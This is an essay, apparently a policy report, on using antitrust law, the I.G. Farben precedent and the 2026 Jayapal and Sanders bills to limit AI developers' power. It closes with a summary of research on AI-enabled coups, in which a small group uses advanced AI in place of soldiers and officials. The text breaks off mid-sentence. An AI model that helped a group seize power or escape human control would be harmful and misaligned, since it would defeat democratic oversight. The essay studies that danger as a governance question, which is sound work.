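The second element requires a link between the conduct and the monopoly, and how strong the link must be depends on what the government asks the court for. The leading case is *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), about Microsoft's efforts to stop the Netscape browser and the Java programming technology from weakening its Windows monopoly. To establish a violation, the government only has to show that the conduct "reasonably appears capable" of contributing significantly to the monopoly. The appeals court kept this standard low because nobody can reconstruct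 how a market would have developed without the violation, and the violator is to blame for that uncertainty.

A court must meet a higher standard to order a break-up. The trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into an operating systems company and an applications company. The appeals court threw out the order, partly because he had held no proper hearing on remedies. It also required "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the market power before a court imposes a structural remedy.

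Google argued that this required proof that it would have lost its monopoly without the contracts. Mehta rejected that reading but still found the link between the contracts and the monopoly too weak. Google had also stayed dominant because it had the best search engine, invested heavily and was well known, and after two trials he could not attribute enough of its dominance to the contracts.

Mehta also objected to selling Chrome because the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail, and because more than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only the American market. Chrome also depends on Google's infrastructure for security, data storage and much else, and he doubted that a new owner could replace it without making the browser worse. A cloud company and its AI laboratory might be just as hard to separate, although developers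 that rent their compute show that the two can work under different owners.

Courts have traditionally ordered break-ups when a company built its monopoly by buying others. They cannot use a break-up as punishment, and the Sherman Act gives them no general power to split companies for political reasons, the way the Allies split I.G. Farben after the Second World War.

### A developer with 5 per cent of sales

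Suppose a developer with 5 per cent of AI model sales has just finished a model two years ahead of anyone else's and uses it only in-house. The Department of Justice finds out and sues.

The department would first have to define a market, usually by asking which products customers would switch between if prices rose. Outsiders can't buy the new model, so it has no customers and no price. The department would have to base its case on the models the developer does sell.

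In that market the developer has no monopoly power. If it doubled its prices, its customers could go to the companies that make the other 95 per cent of sales. The department could argue instead that the developer is attempting to monopolise the market, which the Sherman Act also forbids and for which a dangerous probability of success is enough. A two-year lead might create that probability if the developer planned to sell the new model, but a developer that plans to keep the model to itself isn't trying to win the market.

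Even an attempt to monopolize requires anticompetitive conduct, and the developer has only built something better, which *Grinnell* protects. Keeping the model secret doesn't change that, and refusing to share it usually doesn't either, because American companies generally have no duty to help their rivals. Mehta rejected one of the states' claims partly for this reason. Google's tool for managing advertising campaigns had supported some features for Google's ads but not for Microsoft's, and he ruled that Google had no duty to deal with Microsoft.

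The court would not reach the causal test for a break-up, because there would be no violation to remedy. If it did, the department would have to trace the developer's power to misconduct, and there is none.

The department's options would still be limited if the facts were different. If the developer had used exclusive contracts to keep rivals from renting scarce chips, the department could challenge that conduct, perhaps as attempted monopolisation. The natural remedy would be to cancel the contracts, but the developer would keep its finished model. If the developer instead released the model and won 80 per cent of the market, it would have gained monopoly power lawfully. The law would then restrict what it did next, such as signing exclusive deals. The Sherman Act also restricts agreements between competitors, which is an issue for any joint slowdown of AI development, but this developer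 is acting alone.

### What merger law and European law add

Merger law is more promising, because the government doesn't have to prove that anyone has a monopoly. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and it covers partial stakes. The chemical company du Pont owned a large block of shares in General Motors, which bought du Pont's paints and fabrics. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that the stake violated Section 7, and in 1961, decades after the purchase, it required du Pont to give up all of it. A cloud company that invests in a developer that rents its compute is in a similar position, although the government would still have to show that the investment was likely to harm competition.

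If a large company tried to buy the hypothetical developer, officials could argue that 5 per cent of sales understated its importance. They could also demand internal documents, which might reveal the unreleased model. They could stop a leading developer from extending its lead by buying its closest rival. But if a company builds its lead in-house, there is no merger to review.

European Union law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, whether or not they gained it lawfully. Unfairly high prices can be an abuse, whereas a lawful American monopolist can generally charge what it likes. The Digital Markets Act adds rules that large platforms must follow even if they haven't been found to have abused their position. In November 2025 the European Commission opened inquiries into whether that law should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The next month it opened antitrust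 investigations into Meta's restrictions on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp and into Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' content for AI. These inquiries are about the terms on which companies deal with others. The invented developer would also escape the EU rules on dominance, since 5 per cent of sales is far too small a share to make it dominant.

### Did the courts do too little?

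MLex reports that supporters of a break-up saw the search ruling as a cop-out that left an entrenched monopolist in place. They have a point about Google's payments for default placement, since Mehta accepted that these could weaken his other remedies. The states make the same complaint in their appeal, arguing that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. MLex also describes the order as essentially Google's own proposal, which goes too far. Google had offered no data sharing and wanted the order to last three years rather than the six that Mehta ordered.

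Others think the remedies fitted the violation. ITIF had objected from the start that the government's demands reached well beyond the exclusive contracts that Mehta had found illegal. The law firm Hughes Hubbard points out in *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case* that the ruling was consistent with a brief from eleven former senior antitrust officials who had served under both parties. One of the eleven works for the firm.

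Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the risk of a mistake. The Supreme Court wrote in the du Pont case that courts should resolve doubts about a remedy in the government's favour. Mehta followed that principle when he settled the details of the final judgment, but for Chrome he applied the stricter test from *Microsoft*. Someone who thinks a proven violator should bear the risk will find the outcome timid. Under current law, those who defend leaving Chrome with Google seem to have the better case. It is too early to tell whether the milder remedies will revive competition.

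The rulings in both cases could still change on appeal. In July 2026 federal and state enforcers asked the appeals court in Washington to uphold the search verdict but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the verdict, which would also end the remedies. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," its lawyers argue in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google is also appealing in the advertising case, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. In September the Department of Justice left open whether it would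 appeal the refusal to break up that business.

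## I.G. Farben and the political purpose of break-ups

One objection to treating market power and the seizure of political power as separate harms is that governments have also broken up companies because they feared what those companies, or the states behind them, could do with their strength. The best-known case is I.G. Farben, the German chemical combine that the Allies seized in 1945 and had split up by early 1952. If one break-up can address both harms, the distinction between them may matter less than it seems.

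### Why the Allies seized the company

Several of Germany's largest chemical companies, already partners in a cartel, merged in 1925 to form I.G. Farben, which became the largest chemical company in the world. Poege (2022), in *Competition and Innovation*, credits it with 5.8 per cent of all patents by German inventors, and up to 16.5 per cent in chemistry. During the Second World War it made much of the synthetic fuel and rubber that replaced German imports. It also used slave labour from concentration camps and built one of its most advanced plants at Auschwitz.

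At Potsdam in August 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed to decentralise the German economy to eliminate "the present excessive concentration of economic power", according to the Truman Library's *Report on the Tripartite Conference of Berlin* (1945). The clause mentions cartels, syndicates and trusts but not prices or consumers, and it directly follows one on eliminating Germany's capacity for war.

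The American army had already seized Farben's property in its own zone that July. The U.S. Military Government's *General Order No. 2* said the seizure was meant to destroy the company's war-making potential. It also accused Farben of using its international cartels to hold back other countries' industries and so weaken their defences. If the accusation was right, foreclosure was a means of gaining military advantage, and the harm from market power was hard to separate from the military harm.

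On 30 November the four occupying powers took legal title to all of Farben's assets in Germany. The Control Council's *Law No. 9* set six objectives: reparations, the destruction of plants used only for war, wider ownership of the rest, an end to cartel ties, control of research, and control of production. The break-up was thus only one of the measures the Allies used to keep Germany from rearming.

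### From seventy-five companies to three

The four-power committee stopped work in spring 1947, and each occupying power ran the plants in its zone in its own way. When the Western powers finally ordered Farben's liquidation in August 1950, their law cited excessive economic concentration instead of war guilt, and aimed to promote competition. Schöne (1950), in *Liquidation statt Neuordnung*, noted that the Nuremberg trials had undermined the argument from war guilt. Judges there had acquitted Farben's managers of preparing a war of aggression, although they convicted thirteen of them of other crimes. Schöne also asked where excessive concentration begins and how it could be measured.

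The number of successors shrank as well. In August 1948 American and British officials told a panel of German experts to make the new companies as small as possible, which according to a German memorandum meant about 75 companies. The panel's chairman, Hermann Bücher, had been a close friend of Farben's founder. Müller shows in *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy* that Bücher wrote privately that he had taken the job to keep his friend's creation from falling apart. His panel first asked for more data, then concluded that the Leverkusen plant was indivisible and used its size as the standard for the other companies. France also helped keep the number down, because it preferred influence over one strong company to having many weak ones.

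The break-up of I.G. Farben produced three large companies and about a dozen small ones. The dates below are from Poege, and the other figures are from I.G. Farbenindustrie's *Bericht zur RM-Schlußbilanz und DM-Eröffnungsbilanz*, the accounts of the company in liquidation.

| Successor | Main occupation zone | Date of incorporation | Sales in 1951 | Staff, January 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | American | 7 December 1951 | DM 638m | 21,172 |
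| Bayer | British | 19 December 1951 | DM 891m | 30,433 |
| BASF | French | 30 January 1952 | DM 679m | 26,370 |

If these three had been a market of their own, its concentration index would have been about 3,400 (40² + 31² + 29²), compared with 133 for 75 equal companies. Even 3,400 may understate their market power, since Müller reports that the three tacitly shared out products such as nitrogen and synthetic fibres, and that their managers kept making agreements. But Poege's evidence from product catalogues suggests that the split created a good deal of competition. The three probably competed in some products and avoided competing in others.

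Poege also tested what the split did for innovation. For each class of chemical technology $i$, he calculated how far the eventual break-up would have lowered the concentration index for patents before the war:

$$D_i = \text{HHI}_i^{\text{whole}} - \text{HHI}_i^{\text{split}}$$

If Farben held 30 per cent of the patents in a class and its three successors would have held 10 per cent each, Farben's contribution to the index falls from 900 to 300, so $D_i$ is 600. Patenting followed similar trends in classes with high and low values of $D_i$ until 1952, then grew much faster in the classes with high values. German companies unconnected with Farben did most of the extra patenting, which Poege attributes mainly to ideas spreading from the successors. According to Ederer (2021) in *Discussion of “Competition and Innovation”*, the research also found that new suppliers entered and prices fell.

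The break-up therefore seems to have worked well as competition policy, even though it began as a security measure. It is much harder to show that it made Germany safer, because the Allies had also abolished the German army, occupied the country and helped to build a new state. West Germany also stayed peaceful even though the split did not leave its chemical industry weak. The three main successors' combined sales more than doubled between 1949 and 1951, and their patenting rose after the split.

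According to *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane, 2023), the American Decartelization Branch employed 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak and identified 70 firms or cartels besides Farben as possible targets, but Farben was its only major success. The American military governor, Lucius Clay, refused to break up the makers of ball bearings and locomotives because he wanted Germany "off the back of the American taxpayer". By then the United States also wanted a strong West Germany as a barrier against the Soviet Union.

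Much the same happened in Japan. The zaibatsu were family-controlled groups, such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, that owned banks, mines, factories and trading houses, so they resembled an integrated AI company more than Farben did. The American occupation dissolved their holding companies and sold the families' shares. Under a law of December 1947, the authorities then designated 325 operating companies for possible reorganisation. They split only 11 of them and made 7 others sell plants or shares. They had separately broken the Mitsui and Mitsubishi trading houses into more than a hundred pieces each, but most had merged again by 1959. The Sling's *How the “Grandpa of the VC Industry” Sabotaged the Rule of (Antitrust)* puts much of the blame for the retreat in both countries on one American general, William Draper. The change in policy towards the Soviet Union would probably have weakened both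 programmes even without him.

### Did concentrated industry help the Nazis?

The political case for break-ups depends on whether economic concentration had helped to create the danger of fascism. President Roosevelt thought it had, and in 1938 he described the essence of fascism as private power growing stronger than the democratic state. The law professor Daniel Crane makes a careful modern version of the argument in *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020). He accepts that big business mostly did not support Hitler before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, but argues that extreme concentration helped Hitler to seize total power afterwards and to keep it.

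In February 1933 Hitler met a group of leading industrialists to raise money for an election, and I.G. Farben gave 400,000 marks. In December the government guaranteed the company a price and a market for its synthetic petrol. A new regime could secure much of an essential industry by dealing with a few managers.

The usual reply is that the state directed the firms, not the other way round. The Nazi regime forced Hugo Junkers to give up his aircraft company in 1933, and it founded its own steel company when the existing ones would not mine low-grade German ore. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by the Niskanen Center (an American think tank), objects that a well-known book on Farben documents how the company profited from Nazi aims but not how concentration brings such regimes to power.

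This is a good answer to Roosevelt but a weaker one to Crane, because an industry that is easy for a dictator to direct is dangerous even if its managers never wanted a dictatorship. A bigger problem for Crane is that the Nazis also took control of parts of the economy that were not concentrated. From 1933 they ran farming, with its millions of small producers, through a single compulsory organisation. Concentration probably saved the regime time and trouble, but one country's history cannot show whether Hitler would have failed without it.

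Most of the conduct that concentrated German industry would be illegal under today's antitrust law, so Crane doubts that preventing a repeat requires a major change in enforcement.

Farben's power also differed from decisive AI capability. The company was dangerous in the hands of a government that already had an army and a police force, and it could not have overcome that government by itself. If there had been 75 chemical companies, the regime would have had more managers to win over or threaten, which might have slowed it down. Spreading control across more managers would not help against a small group whose AI could replace soldiers and officials.

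### Political aims in American antitrust

Crane thinks that the Decartelization Branch's findings in Germany also influenced the Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950, which tightened American merger law. By the 1970s, though, many lawyers and economists wanted antitrust to address only economic effects.

Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979, quoted in Crane's 2018 *Antitrust and Democracy*) that Congress had political dangers in mind when it wrote the antitrust laws, and that courts should not ignore those dangers. He feared that concentrated wealth would create pressure against democracy and that a few executives would control too many other people's lives. He also thought that an economy with only a few giant companies would push the government into controlling them more closely. But he didn't want antitrust to protect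 small businesses from competition or to redistribute income.

Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) is closer to the case of AI, because it deals with rules that keep layers apart. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, since a railway with its own coal mines could squeeze the independent mines along its line. Later rules kept banks out of most other businesses and limited television networks' ownership of the programmes they broadcast. Khan found that, besides low prices, lawmakers and regulators had wanted to remove conflicts of interest, keep essential systems resilient, protect a diversity of voices and prevent too much power from collecting in one place.

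Defenders of the consumer-welfare standard, the view that antitrust should judge conduct by its effect on consumers, reply that such aims give courts no test to apply. Robert Bork made the classic case in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). If a merger would cut prices by 3 per cent but give the new company more influence over Congress, a judge could estimate the price cut, at least roughly. But nobody could tell her how much influence is too much or how many dollars of savings would make up for it, so the result would depend on her politics. A government could also use so vague a standard to punish companies that opposed it, which would undermine the democracy the standard was meant to protect.

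This reply seems right as an objection to political balancing by judges, and Schöne made much the same complaint about the law of 1950. It is weaker against the rules Khan describes. Congress did the balancing once, in 1906, and after that a court mostly had to find out whether a railway owned the coal it was carrying. A statute that separated clouds from models could be just as easy to apply. Legislators would still have to decide whether the rule's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and they would have no measure of political safety to check it against afterwards.

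Pitofsky and Khan show that political aims have a proper place in competition policy. But they worried about power that comes from wealth, size or control of something everyone needs. Neither was writing about a company whose power came from having far more capable technology than anyone else.

### Whether a trained model can be divided

The break-up of Farben took place within one layer. Each of the three large successors kept its own laboratories, plants and products. Poege contrasts this with the 1984 break-up of the American telephone company AT&T, which separated its research laboratories from its regional operating companies. The Farben case is therefore a much better precedent for splitting a leading AI developer into several developers than for separating the AI stack.

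The Allies could divide Farben because most of its strength was in physical places. A plant at Leverkusen, for example, went to Bayer along with its workers. The patents could have been harder to divide, since inventions from one site were often useful at another. The Allies mostly assigned each patent to the successor whose site had produced it, so BASF got more than 2,200 from its own units and only 26 from other units. But they also gave every successor a free licence to use the rest, which in effect gave each one a copy of the knowledge.

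A trained model is more like I.G. Farben's patents than its plants. Its weights are files, and copying them costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Deleting half of the weights would probably make the model useless rather than half as capable. An authority that split a developer in two would therefore have to give the model to one successor or a copy to both.

If only one successor gets the model, its lead over the rest of the industry is the same as before. If both successors get a copy, the lead of the best model over the second best immediately disappears. For example, if the developer's model scores 170 on some measure of capability and the closest competitor's scores 160, the lead falls from 10 points to zero because the top two scores are now both 170. Neither successor has sole control, and each has an equally good system with which to resist the other. However, the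 competitor with 160 is just as far behind, and two groups can now misuse the model instead of one. They might also cooperate, as Farben's successors did.

Chips and researchers are more like Farben's plants, because giving them to one company takes them away from another. With half the chips each, both successors would train their next models more slowly, which might let other developers catch up. But the split could also lead the successors and their competitors to invent more, as Farben's break-up did in chemistry.

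The Allies had advantages that no peacetime authority would have. They held the plants by military force, the owners could not stop them, and the board had lost its powers. Even so, they took six and a half years from the first seizure to set up the last of the three large successors. An AI developer could use a lead, or lose it, in a fraction of that time. Direct control of the company's property and research protected the Allies in the meantime. A government could likewise seize an AI developer's models and data centres, but the officials in charge would then have sole control of the most capable system.

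## Two 2026 proposals in Congress to separate AI businesses

Congress can forbid a combination of businesses, as it did with railways and their coal mines, without anyone having to show that a company has broken the law. A new statute could therefore spare the government most of what it had to prove against Google. Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed such a rule in 2026, and both call it structural separation. Jayapal's rule would separate AI infrastructure from models, while Sanders's would separate AI from all other business without dividing the AI stack.

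### Jayapal: infrastructure or AI systems

Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released her National AI Charter Act on 1 October. It is a framework for a law, not yet a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, much as a national bank does. A new federal authority would charter companies worth less than $1bn, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Larger companies would need approval from Congress. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years.

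Under Jayapal's framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Ramzanali's draft law addresses the same foreclosure problem, but her framework goes further in other ways. It would bar chartered companies from taking part in search or social media, and from owning businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. It would also prohibit interlocking boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundles.

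On 1 December an interviewer asked Jayapal whether Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. She said it would, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. The title refers to the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929. Amazon has its headquarters in Jayapal's district.

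The choice would be easy for Amazon, which would surely sell its models. If it kept them, it would lose its cloud and probably its online shop, because an AI company could not own a retailer. Google would face a similar choice with much more at stake, since keeping its AI laboratory would mean giving up its search engine, its cloud and probably its chips.

The framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the rules would apply to particular corporate structures. If infrastructure in Jayapal's framework includes the private data centres that Ramzanali exempts, Google could not keep its laboratory by selling only the business that rents capacity to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic could never build their own data centres. The ban on search is also unclear. ChatGPT searches the web, and Judge Mehta found that chatbots can do a similar job to search engines. Read literally, the ban might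 keep OpenAI out of its main business, which is presumably not what Jayapal intends.

### Sanders: AI or everything else

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 18 June. Most of it concerns a tax that companies would pay in shares. The separation rule takes up two pages at the end, and its effect depends on a definition in the tax part of the U.S. Senate bill. A company falls under both the tax and the separation rule if it takes in more than $200m a year from any of these activities:

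- AI data centres;
- chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI;
- developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations;
- advanced robotics.

Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury would adjust the 10²⁵ figure every year as training methods improve.

Section 4 then requires such a company to give up every business not on the list. It could not own or finance an outside business, share directors with one or enter a joint venture with one, and no company in another line of business could own it. But the list includes chips, data centres and models, so one company could still own all three layers of the AI stack.

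| Company | Under Jayapal's framework | Under Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Chooses between its cloud and its models | Keeps chips, AI data centres and models together, apart from its shop |
| Google | Chooses between its cloud and its models; cannot combine models with search | Keeps chips, AI data centres and models together, apart from search |
| Meta | Cannot combine models with social networks | Keeps models and AI data centres together, apart from its social networks |
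| Nvidia | Keeps its chips but probably not its stakes in developers | Keeps its AI chips and its stakes in developers, apart from its gaming business |
| OpenAI | Keeps its models but might not be able to own data centres | May own chips and data centres |

These are inferences from the rules and from what each company owns, and a final text could change several of them.

In the earlier example of a cloud company that gains $400m by cutting off a rival developer, Jayapal's rule would remove the gain. Sanders's bill would not, because it does nothing about foreclosure through compute. It would do more about access to customers. An independent Google search engine would have no particular reason to prefer Google's models, although the two companies could still sign a contract.

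Sanders proposed separation for a different reason. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says the separation ensures "the public receives an ownership stake in only the AI business". Without it, the Treasury would also own half of Amazon's other businesses, including its warehouses.

The drafting of Sanders's bill is rough in places. It sets no minimum stake and does not explain what it means for one entity to "hold" another, whereas Ramzanali's draft treats a stake of 25 per cent as control. Taken literally, Sanders's bill would bar a pension fund from owning a single share in Nvidia. It would also require the Federal Trade Commission to make existing companies complete the separation within 90 days of enactment, although the Allies took more than six years to break up I.G. Farben.

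### Half the shares and half the votes

After the separation, each AI company would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of the company. If a company has $N$ shares and the public is to hold a fraction $t$ of the enlarged total, the number of new shares $x$ follows from

$$\frac{x}{N + x} = t \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{t}{1-t}\,N$$

At $t = 0.5$ this gives $x = N$, so a company with 100 shares issues another 100, and an investor who owned 10 per cent now owns 5 per cent. If a company underpays, the bill raises $t$ to 0.6, and the company would have to issue 150 new shares in total.

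Whenever the company issued new shares, including to staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number so that the fund kept its half. Private owners alone would bear the dilution when a developer sold shares to pay for compute. The fund would also receive half of each class of shares, so a founder who controls a company through shares with extra votes would have to share that control.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, values the fund at $7tn, which implies that the companies are worth twice that. An annual payout of 5 per cent would be $350bn, or a little over $1,000 per American. That money would have to come from company dividends because the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies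 unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would choose four commissioners from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's lists. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would also put representatives on each company's board, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when that reduces profit.

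With half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. In practice it would need only a few other shareholders on its side, and many small shareholders never vote. It would therefore come close to controlling every large AI company in the country.

The bill tries to limit this by barring the commission from using its votes in a way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating," the competitive conduct of two companies in the same market. That restriction is in tension with Sanders's wish to give Americans "the ability to slow it down". It would probably forbid the commission from using its votes to make OpenAI and Anthropic each hold back a new model for six months, because that would have the effect of coordinating two competitors. The commission could hold back one company alone, but the others would have no reason to wait.

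### Which provisions act on capability

Both politicians name many more harms than the academic proposals do. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) quotes her objecting to "mass surveillance" and to a market that gives a very few companies "all the power over our data". In *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), she also names chatbots that harm children, lost jobs, weapons of mass destruction and "any scenario where AI could escape human control".

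In his press release, Sanders names threats to "jobs, privacy rights and mental health" and objects to letting "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" determine the future of the technology. That objection is closer to the danger of a small group taking power than anything in Ramzanali's draft, but Sanders is mainly worried about who gets rich from AI and who decides how companies use it. Neither politician describes a developer using a secret model to overcome the government.

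Some of their provisions could still matter in that case. The table separates rules about ownership from rules about what AI systems can do, and shows whether each would apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

| Provision | Proposal | Acts on | Reaches a model kept in-house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate infrastructure from AI systems | Jayapal | Market structure | No |
| Keep AI companies out of search, social media and retail | Jayapal | Market structure | No |
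| Federal testing and approval before release | Jayapal | Capability | Not before the developer seeks to release it |
| Emergency shutdown on inspectors' orders | Jayapal | Capability | Possibly |
| Charter with renewal every ten years | Jayapal | Both | Possibly, depending on its terms |
| Separate AI from other business | Sanders | Market structure | No |
| Transfer half of the shares | Sanders | Ownership | No |
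| Votes and board seats | Sanders | Ownership, and capability if the commission chooses | Yes |

Testing before release is the strongest safety measure in Jayapal's framework. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities, and officials and certified non-profit organisations could keep testing them once they were in use. This could catch a model that helps users build weapons, but it would do less about a developer that misuses its own model. If testing took four months, customers would wait that long while the developer's staff used the model every day. The rule could widen the gap between what the developer has and what everybody else can use. A developer that never planned to release a model would not have to submit it for testing.

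Other parts of the framework might address this gap. Executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. If these rules cover internal systems, hiding a dangerous one would be a crime, and the government could shut the system down. The rules would work without separating the company from any cloud business it owned.

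Sanders's bill doesn't require testing or licences. It uses its threshold of 10²⁵ operations only to help determine which companies must pay the tax and separate their businesses. But the public's representatives on the boards could learn about unreleased models. If the commission then slowed the leading developer, that developer's lead would shrink. The power to slow it would come from public ownership of the company, so Sanders could remove the separation rule from the bill without losing that power.

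The leading developer would still be ahead at first under either proposal, as it would under Ramzanali's draft. Jayapal's rule would cut Google's laboratory off from its parent's chips, while Sanders's bill would let the laboratory keep using them. Sanders's bill might not apply to a small developer, since one with the world's best model and sales of $150m would fall below the threshold.

### Supporters and critics

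Sanders argues that companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share in the wealth and have a say in the decisions. The bill's findings cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk in support. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and Anthropic has suggested something similar, but neither proposal would give a federal commission half of the votes. When Sanders met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the two remained far apart on the size of the public's stake, according to Newsday (2026). Sanders dismissed the idea of companies giving up 5 per cent of their profits as an attempt to "buy off the public".

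The most detailed criticism is *An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, a conservative-leaning think tank. It warns that suppliers would care more about their relationship with the White House than about the quality of their products, and that AI companies could use the government's directors to lobby for rules against newcomers. It also objects that one shareholder would sit on the boards of competing companies, which the Clayton Act generally forbids individuals to do. It doubts that anyone could enforce the clause against coordination when every representative has the same goals.

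The American Action Forum overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal, since index funds own shares in many competing companies without being prosecuted. The worry about coordination is still reasonable, because index funds don't send directors to every company's board with the same instructions. The bill is meant to take AI out of the hands of a few companies, but it would give seven people a large say over all of them.

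Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could find the money elsewhere, and would be under pressure to do so if every voter's annual payment depended on those companies.

Jayapal supports a charter because, she argues, harm from AI spreads too fast for fines and lawsuits to stop it. Her office also argues that lobbyists have stalled narrower bills one at a time. In *Charting a New Course on AI Regulation*, Dayen (2026) introduces an interview with her by asking why the country needs new regulations if it doesn't enforce existing law. Her framework partly addresses this, because a company could also lose its charter for breaking an existing law, but that would help only if someone was willing to revoke the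 charter.

The charter would give politicians a great deal of power over individual companies. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. He wrote two weeks before Jayapal released her framework, but his objection to White House control could apply to her new authority. If the largest companies went to Congress instead, the decision would still be political. Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter in 1816, and the renewal became such a bitter party dispute that President Andrew Jackson vetoed it in 1832. The $1bn threshold is also very low for an industry in which investors valued Anthropic at $965bn in mid-2026, so a start-up could need an act of Congress just as it began to compete with the leaders.

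The industry's alternative is to regulate itself. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September, two days before Jayapal's announcement. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and lets no public authority impose penalties. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by late October the companies were building a national structure to govern themselves.

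### Prospects in the next Congress

Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, according to Columbia Gorge News, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Jayapal still has to turn her framework into a bill. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, and Jayapal sits on the House Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust law.

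That is a better position than either had in 2026, but it may not be enough. In 2021 the same committee approved Jayapal's Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a bipartisan bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. It didn't become law, even though Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. This time any bill would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. He put his name to the companies' self-regulation agreement, so he seems unlikely to sign a law that requires them to hold a charter or break up.

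The Senate's rules are another obstacle, because most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A special budget procedure lets taxes pass with a simple majority. Sanders's share transfer might qualify for it, but the separation rule probably would not, because it raises no money by itself.

A public stake in AI companies is more likely than either form of separation. Trump said in June that pieces of the companies "could be given to the American public", and his administration has already taken shares in more than a dozen companies in other deals, according to the American Action Forum. If he and the Democrats agreed on anything from Sanders's bill, it would most likely be a smaller stake with fewer votes, in companies that are not split up.

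## How sole control of the best AI could become political power

Neither Jayapal nor Sanders explains how a company with the best AI could use it to take over a government. The most detailed account is Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. The three researchers think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of corporate or government frontier AI projects. They are writing about future systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

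### Why coups have needed people

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that dictators depend on police officers, censors and bureaucrats, any of whom might shirk, leak or conspire. The most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous, because a general who wins wars can also lead a coup. Dictators have therefore usually preferred loyal subordinates to talented ones, and have governed badly as a result.

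People planning a coup have the same problem before they control anything, because they depend on many more people than they recruit. Very few people may take an active part. Davidson and colleagues mention coups that succeeded with 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and with ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. But the rest of the army has to stand aside. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

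AI would weaken this check if it could do the supporters' work. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, nearly sixty times what OpenAI used in December 2025. Those chips could perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the number of copies the company could run would be between

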